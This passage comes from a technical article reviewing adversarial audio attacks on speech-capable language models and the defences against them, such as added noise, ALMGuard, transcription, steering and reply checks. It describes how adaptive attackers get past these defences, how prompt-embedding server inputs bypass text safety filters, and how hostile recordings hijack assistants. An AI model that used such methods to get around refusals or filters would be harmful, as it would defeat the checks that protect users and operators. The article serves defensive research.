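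Chen and colleagues also tried to detect attacks by hiding some of the audio tokens and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. At the setting where the rates of missed attacks and false alarms were equal, both were between 21% and 36%. When they instead distorted the recording itself, for example by filtering it, the test separated hostile from harmless sound little better than guessing.

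Monitoring the model's attention worked best. Hostile recordings drew attention away from the user's instruction, and a detector trained on this pattern caught 93% of attacks; 98% of its alarms were correct. When the attacker adapted to evade it, the detector caught only 69% of attacks, and the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. The detector also needs access to the model's internals, which the company running the model has but its customers usually don't.

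### Who can supply continuous inputs?

A user who wants forbidden help controls the whole recording and usually the typed text too, and doesn't need to hide the sound from anyone. An optimised recording is only one way for this user to get around refusals, since a persuasive spoken request often works as well.

Someone who supplies a recording to another person's assistant has less control but can do a different kind of harm. The recording might be a video that the user asks the assistant to summarise, a voice in an online meeting, or a file that an agent finds on the web. It reaches the model as a digital file or stream, so it isn't degraded by being played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded.

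A program that sends requests to a model server may be able to skip sound altogether. vLLM's documentation page *Prompt Embedding Inputs* explains that a client can send vectors in place of words through two of the server's interfaces. In the chat interface, a client can place them anywhere in a message, mixed with ordinary text, and the server inserts them directly into the model's input. Someone using this feature isn't confined to the reachable set, so they have the freedom that embedding-space attacks require.

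Other companies document the same feature. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron*, updated in June 2026, recommends it when another system, such as an image or audio encoder, has already produced the vectors. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* presents it as a privacy measure, because the server never receives the original words. A safety filter that checks the text of incoming prompts would therefore have no text to check.

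The feature is off by default. vLLM advises operators to enable it only for trusted users, warning that vectors of the wrong shape may crash the server. The warning doesn't mention refusals. *vLLM Multimodal*, NVIDIA's guide to a related product called Dynamo, treats the source of the data as a security matter. Dynamo rejects images, sound and precomputed embeddings by default so that it doesn't process untrusted material by accident.

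Hostile vectors add little to the threat if the server runs an unmodified public model, because anyone can already fine-tune that model. The risk is greater if the server's model can use private data or tools, or if it is a private fine-tuned version of a public model. Results from Gupta and colleagues suggest that vectors prepared on the public version might still work on the private one, but they tested only 13 related versions of one small Llama model, with no more than 800 steps of fine-tuning.

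## Which defences have been tried, and how well do they hold?

Developers can apply defences to the sound, the backbone's activations, its weights, or the reply. Many of these defences look strong at first because researchers tested them with hostile recordings made on an undefended model. An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and makes the recording with it in place.

In the frequency audit of *AdvWave-P*, deleting any one band of the noise defeated most attacks, but new noise designed for only half the frequencies usually succeeded.

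### Adding or removing noise

Hostile noise depends on precise values, so adding a little random noise may disrupt it while leaving the speech intelligible. In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) tested this on speech models they had built from Flan-T5 and Mistral-7B. They froze the original language model weights but trained LoRA modules inside the model, as SALMONN's developers did. The attacker had white-box access and altered each recording of a harmful question separately.

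Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 90.3% to 93.9% of the recordings that the models had originally handled safely. Adding random noise with a thousandth of the speech's energy reduced the rate to between 0% and 2.2%. Even noise with a millionth of the speech's energy, about as faint as the hostile noise, reduced it to between 2.9% and 8.1%.

An adaptive attacker regained most of the success that the defence had taken away. On one Flan-T5 model, the attack succeeded 68.2% of the time against the defence, compared with 90.9% without it. The attacker now needed noise with about a tenth of the speech's energy instead of a millionth, which made it far easier to hear. That would hinder someone hiding an attack in another person's recording, but not a user attacking their own assistant. Peri and colleagues limited how long the attacker could search for effective noise, and acknowledge that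 a longer search might succeed more often.

Adding random noise as a defence also makes models less helpful in ordinary use. With noise at a thousandth of the speech's energy, the number of helpful replies to 100 harmless questions fell from 81 to 69 in one model, 79 to 71 in another and 42 to 30 in a third. Noise can also make a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. SpeechGPT, a 2023 model, gave harmful answers to more than 20% of the recordings it had previously handled safely when researchers added noise and tried each one three times.

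*SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) measured how stronger noise affects Qwen2-Audio, a 2024 model. At the loudest noise setting, the model's word error rate rose from 2.64% to 27.88% on clear recordings of people reading aloud, and from 5.25% to 58.10% on harder recordings.

Noise-removal software did less damage, increasing the error rate on the clear recordings to 3.40%. It also raised the share of attacked recordings that drew no harmful reply from 20.5% to 99.2%. But the attacker didn't know about the software, and the scoring counted meaningless replies as safe.

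### Using a perturbation as a defence

A continuous input can also push a frozen model towards refusing. In *ALMGuard*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) optimised one perturbation that the developer adds to every incoming spectrogram. They fitted it to make the model refuse recordings of 50 harmful requests under three kinds of attack.

To protect ordinary speech, the defence changes only 48 of the spectrogram's 128 frequency bands, those with the highest ratio of influence on refusal to influence on transcription. Qwen2-Audio's word error rate rose from 6.85% to 8.70% with this restriction and to 26.85% without it.

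The table gives attack success rates averaged across four models from 2024 and 2025. The example-based prompt puts two harmful requests with refusals before the user's request.

| Attack | No defence | Random noise | Example-based prompt | ALMGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised noise after the request | 53.5% | 15.0% | 22.3% | 4.6% |
| Optimised noise over the request | 68.5% | 22.4% | 27.7% | 7.8% |
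| Universal noise before the request | 29.3% | 15.4% | 20.2% | 1.9% |
| Repeated rewording | 39.1% | 35.5% | 24.7% | 26.3% |
| Examples of harmful answers | 18.3% | 21.2% | 2.3% | 10.9% |
| Persuasive wording | 41.2% | 42.9% | 32.4% | 36.0% |

ALMGuard works well against hostile noise but poorly against persuasive speech. Defences that alter the sound do little against such speech, because the danger is in the words, which the model is supposed to understand.

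Random noise was also less dependable than the SpeechGuard results suggested. It cut the success rate of attacks that placed hostile noise after the request from 86.4% to 3.7% on Qwen2-Audio, but only from 78.1% to 54.8% on LLaMA-Omni, another 2024 model.

Jin and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect protection against new attacks. For a perturbation δ and *n* independent training recordings, with probability at least 1 − α,

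average loss on new attacks ≤ average loss in training + √(ln(2/α) / 2*n*)

The loss, scaled from 0 to 1, measures how far the model is from giving the desired refusal. If the 50 requests under three attacks count as 150 independent recordings, then at 95% confidence the last term is √(3.69/300) ≈ 0.11. But the theorem applies only if δ is chosen before seeing those recordings, and the team fitted δ to them. It also assumes that new attacks come from the same distribution as the training attacks, whereas an adaptive attacker looks for exceptions.

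Most of the protection disappeared when Jin and colleagues let the attacker adapt to the defences. On LLaMA-Omni, ALMGuard had cut the success rate of attacks that place noise after the request from 78.1% to 2.9%. Against an attacker who knew its protective perturbation, it reduced success by only 11.9%, leaving a rate of roughly two-thirds. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time against each of the other five defences. Those optimised to survive waveform smoothing were stronger than the original attacks.

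The effect on ordinary use varies by model. On a ten-point scale of reply quality, Qwen2-Audio fell from 6.25 to 5.69. Qwen2.5-Omni, which needed changes to all 128 bands, fell from 7.26 to 6.02. One model, Lyra-Base, improved slightly.

### Warnings and input guards

A developer can also tell the model to watch for harmful requests, or put a separate classifier in front of it. Feng and colleagues tried both on their ten open models, against an attacker without access to the weights.

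| Defence | Average success of plain requests and five attacks | Success of voice changes | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 45.8% | 17.1% |
| VoiceShield, an input classifier | 16.5% | 44.1% | 30.7% |
| Warning in the prompt | 6.4% | 9.8% | 46.1% |

VoiceShield, a defence based on Whisper, cut the success rate of jailbreak instructions read aloud from 17.6% to 0.4%. It reduced the success rate of plain harmful requests less, from 7.1% to 4.4%, so it may be better at detecting the typical language of jailbreaks than at detecting harm. It had almost no effect on attacks that changed the voice, accent, emotion or language, where the attacker had 20 tries. It added only 0.136 seconds per request.

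The warning stopped far more attacks, but it also made the models refuse nearly half of all harmless requests. With the best safety prompt in JALMBench, attacks succeeded much more often, at an average rate of 34.1%, so how well a warning works depends heavily on its wording and on the attacks. None of these tests used sound optimised against the defence.

### Transcribing the speech first

A more thorough change is to put a complete speech recogniser in front of the backbone and pass on only the transcript. The backbone then receives only token embeddings, the kind of input its developers used to train and test its refusals.

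This makes the channel much narrower. A four-second question might come to 15 tokens from a vocabulary of about 128,000. At about 17 bits per token, that is about 255 bits, whereas four seconds of inaudible noise can carry about 384,000. A few hundred bits can still express a jailbreak, but only one that would also work when typed.

An attacker can still make the recogniser output a chosen phrase. They can then do anything someone typing could, including enter strings that a voice can't pronounce. A forged command remains dangerous because the backbone cannot detect that the user never said it.

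Transcription removes whatever the words don't convey. An accurate transcript is the same for a panicked voice as for a calm one, so the attacks Qian and Li made through delivery alone would have no effect. But the assistant would also miss real panic, along with sarcasm, music and background sounds. The recogniser also adds delay, because the backbone has to wait for the text, and any transcription errors carry through to every later step.

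A developer can get some of the benefit without giving up direct audio by sending the sound to the backbone and also running a text safety filter on a transcript. When an attacker adds quiet noise to a harmful spoken request, the transcript may still contain the request, and the filter can block it. The filter will miss attacks that pair a harmless-sounding recording with a harmful typed request, as in many of the SALMONN experiments.

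### Repairing activations

Other defences leave the weights fixed but change activations while the model runs. Djanibekov and colleagues looked for the neurons that changed most between a clean recording and its attacked version. They then replaced those neurons' values with the ones from the clean recording, a technique called activation patching.

Patching 5% of the candidate neurons in Qwen2-Audio's language model gave the best balance between defence and ordinary performance. Defence success rates were as high as 99% across the patching methods tested. In ordinary use, the 5% version scored 6.80 out of 10 for reply quality, compared with 6.77 for the undefended model, but its word error rate on clear speech was 3.15%, up from 2.64%.

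The safety and quality figures come from different versions of the defence. The safety tests used replacement values from the original, unattacked recording, which a deployed system would never have. The quality tests used noise-removal software to estimate a clean version, as a real system would have to. If hostile noise survives the software, it will affect the replacement values too. The method also triples the computation.

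Djanibekov and colleagues gave the attacker white-box access only to the undefended model, so the attacker never tried to get past the patching. This weakens their argument that white-box access makes their tests cover the strongest attackers.

### Steering towards refusal

Steering adds a vector to the model's activations to make refusal more likely. *SARSteer* (2026) reports that vectors calculated from speech had the opposite effect. On Qwen2-Audio, one raised the attack success rate for a set of harmful spoken requests from 51.6% to 84.0%, and another raised it to 90.8%.

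The 84.0% result may have occurred because the vector pointed the wrong way. The team subtracted the average activation for harmful requests from the average for harmless ones, then added the difference. Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction runs from harmless to harmful, so adding the team's vector should weaken refusals. The 90.8% result is harder to explain, because that vector ran from requests the model had answered to requests it had refused, and adding it should have strengthened refusals. The same kind of vector slightly improved safety on Voxtral Mini. These results therefore don't rule out finding a useful direction from speech, and Foo and Lee found one that affected refusals when they removed it.

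SARSteer takes its direction from text instead. The team ran each harmful recording with and without a short typed refusal added to the prompt, and averaged the difference in activations to get a vector *v*. Adding *v* directly would also make the model refuse harmless requests. So they found the ten directions in which activations for harmless requests varied most, collected them in a matrix *U*, and removed that part of *v*:

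*v*′ = *v* − *UU*ᵀ*v*

Adding *v*′ lowered the success rate from 51.6% to 10.8% on Qwen2-Audio, but had a much smaller effect on newer models. Each cell in the table gives the share of harmful requests the model answered, followed by the share of harmless requests it refused.

| Model | No defence | Warning in the prompt | SARSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni (2025) | 42.0%, 0.0% | 25.2%, 54.4% | 31.2%, 0.8% |
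| Qwen3-Omni (2025) | 7.2%, 1.0% | 3.6%, 55.2% | 5.2%, 1.6% |
| Voxtral Mini (2025) | 34.0%, 0.4% | 2.4%, 54.0% | 30.0%, 0.8% |

The harmless requests closely resembled the harmful ones; one, for example, asked for an official bank statement instead of a fake one. This makes the test a demanding one for over-refusal, the tendency to decline safe requests. The problem barely showed on an easier benchmark of general audio questions, where the same warning raised Qwen2-Audio's refusals only from 1.23% to 2.78%.

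SARSteer avoids most over-refusal, but on Voxtral Mini it prevents few harmful answers. Qwen3-Omni without any defence was safer than Qwen2-Audio with SARSteer and refused only 1% of harmless requests.

The published adaptive tests don't show how well SARSteer would withstand a capable attacker. Gradient-optimised noise got harmful answers from the undefended Qwen2-Audio only 24.4% of the time, less than half the rate for clean speech, so the attack failed even without a defence. Rewording the requests was a better test. On 50 requests to Kimi-Audio, a 2025 model, it succeeded 58% of the time without SARSteer and 10% with it.

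### Separating refusal from the type of input

In June 2026, *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* identified a reason text refusal directions can fail on other kinds of input. Image activations lay along the refusal direction whether or not the images were harmful, so strengthening that part of the activation made models refuse safe images too.

The team's solution, MARS, estimates what all images have in common by averaging the activations for randomly coloured images. It subtracts this average, μ, and measures how far the remainder lies along the refusal direction *r̂*. It pushes the model towards refusal only if the result is positive.

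Suppose *r̂* is (1, 0), and the activations are (2.5, 2) for a safe image and (4, 2) for an unsafe one. Their components along *r̂* are 2.5 and 4. If μ is (3, 1), subtracting it from the activations changes these components to −0.5 and 1, so only the unsafe image triggers the push.

MARS raised refusals of unsafe images from 14.2% to 78.5% in Qwen3-VL, while refusals of safe images rose from 0.1% to 2.2%. In Molmo2, refusals of unsafe images rose from 0.2% to 68.1%, and refusals of safe images from 0.1% to 7.3%. Without the subtraction, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the safe images. On hostile videos, the gain ranged from 7.2 percentage points in InternVL 3.5 to 59.4 in Qwen3-VL. The defence also lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on a general test of images and text from 50.8% to 38.2%.

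These experiments did not include audio. A similar correction might work for sound, perhaps with harmless noise in place of coloured images. But MARS acts only when it detects a signal along the refusal direction. At least one known text attack works by suppressing that signal, and a sound that did the same could prevent the defence from acting.

Steering also weakens the main guarantee of freezing, because the model no longer computes the same function even though its stored weights stay the same. Typed requests will get the same replies as before only if the developer turns steering off when there is no audio.

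### Training the backbone to resist

In adversarial training, a developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to refuse anyway. Searching for hostile words at every step is slow, so in 2024 Sophie Xhonneux and colleagues instead shifted the embeddings of typed requests directly, within a small distance ε. Their models became harder to jailbreak with text. Latent adversarial training, which Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues developed further that year, applies the shifts to activations inside the model.

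Both methods train the model against shifts of limited size. An adapter's vectors may lie much further than ε from the embeddings of any typed request, so resistance learned near text embeddings might not extend to sound. Latent training may be more likely to extend to sound, because Foo and Lee found that Qwen2.5-Omni uses largely the same refusal direction for speech and text in its middle layers.

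Circuit breakers, introduced by Andy Zou and colleagues in 2024, train the model so that its internal states become disordered when it starts to produce harmful content. This interrupts the answer even if the model has not refused. In the original tests, embedding-space attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time. Later that year, Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler made a few changes to the attack and raised its success rate to 100%.

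More recent results are mixed. *MixAT* (2025) combined continuous shifts with hostile wording during training. Fewer than 20% of requests then succeeded with any of the attacks tested, compared with more than 50% for earlier defences. But Zhang and Yuan's 2025 embedding attack still had an average success rate of 77.39% against models with extra safety training.

There is less evidence for audio. Feng and colleagues describe a 2025 system that combined a speech encoder with Flan-T5. It used adversarial training on synthetic harmful speech and was safer than a version with standard safety training. Another method, SEA, trains models on artificial embeddings that stand in for hostile inputs, so developers don't need to collect recordings.

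Ordinary safety training on speech is not enough to protect a model from hostile audio. Peri and colleagues' Mistral model gave safe, relevant replies to 3.9% of typed harmful questions. After safety training with speech, it gave such replies to 81.1% of spoken harmful questions, but optimised noise still defeated more than 90% of the safe replies.

The amount of training data matters too. The SARSteer paper retrained Qwen2-Audio with RRS, a 2025 method that reshapes the model's internal states, but used 100 examples instead of the roughly 2,100 in the original RRS work. The attack success rate barely changed, going from 51.6% to 52.4%.

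Adversarial training and circuit breakers both change the backbone. A developer who wants to keep the backbone frozen can still start from one its makers have already hardened and train the audio parts around it.

Hardening the encoder is another option. In 2024 Christian Schlarmann and colleagues did this with CLIP, a widely used image encoder, by training it to give similar outputs for an image and slightly altered versions of it. The language models connected to it became more resistant to such alterations without being retrained. Hardening an audio encoder in the same way would shrink the part of the reachable set that an attacker can get to with quiet noise, but it would not protect against persuasive speech.

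### Checking the reply

A classifier can check the reply without information about how the request arrived. If its only input is the reply's text, hostile audio can influence it only through the words the backbone generates.

In a method called ECSO, a model checks its own reply and rewrites it if it finds a problem. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* reports that, against jailbreaks that use images, ECSO raised the share of safe replies from 41.0% to 91.3% for Molmo2 but lowered it from 37.4% to 35.2% for Gemma 3. The paper criticises ECSO for leaving the image out of the check. This can hide the context that makes a reply harmful, but it also keeps the hostile input away from the check.

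A separate classifier can be more reliable. SARSteer compared human labels for 500 replies from five audio models with the verdicts of the language model that had scored its experiments. The language model missed 3 of 186 harmful replies and wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. All 43 began with a refusal and went on to discuss the subject harmlessly, so blocking them would have done users little harm. The judge in the AdvWave-P audit did worse, missing 13.1% of harmful replies.

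These judges scored experiments in which nobody was trying to deceive them. An attacker who expects a check could try to make the model reply in code or spread an answer over several turns. Even the best reply filter in JALMBench left attacks with an average success rate of 35.7%.

Checking a reply before it is spoken delays the conversation. Feng and colleagues' language model judge took about 0.7 seconds to check the reply to a plain request. If the assistant starts speaking before the check finishes, it may say something harmful before it can be stopped.

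A content filter is poorly suited to catching a hijacked assistant. If the assistant writes an email, the filter can't tell from the reply alone that the user never asked for one. AudioHijack tested having models compare their replies with the user's instruction, but this caught only 28% of attacks. A stronger protection is to have ordinary software, rather than the model, ask the user to confirm before anything is sent. Hostile audio might change what the model proposes, but it couldn't remove the confirmation step.

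### What can a developer promise without retraining?

The defences differ in whether they preserve the backbone's behaviour on typed requests, and in how they fare when the attacker adapts.

| Defence | Same replies to typed requests? | Against an attacker who adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Yes | 68.2% success on one model |
| ALMGuard | Yes | Roughly two-thirds success on one model |
| Transcription | Yes | Attacker is limited to what text can do |
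| Steering | Only if switched off for text | No convincing test |
| Reply check | Yes, unless it blocks one | No test with optimised sound |

Transcription offers the strongest guarantee of these defences because the backbone handles speech as it would handle the same words typed, apart from recognition errors. It does not stop harmful requests that the backbone would also accept as text, and users lose everything that a transcript leaves out.

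If the product has to process tone or music, the developer can't make that promise. Noise and protective perturbations may still stop reused attacks and force an adaptive attacker to make the sound more noticeable. They help most when people play recordings from strangers, and least when users try to jailbreak their own assistant.

A reply check covers both cases if the harm is visible in the text. It can be combined with any of the other defences because it needs no access to the backbone's weights or activations. If the assistant can take actions, the developer can guarantee more by limiting which tools it may use without confirmation than by trying to detect every hostile sound.
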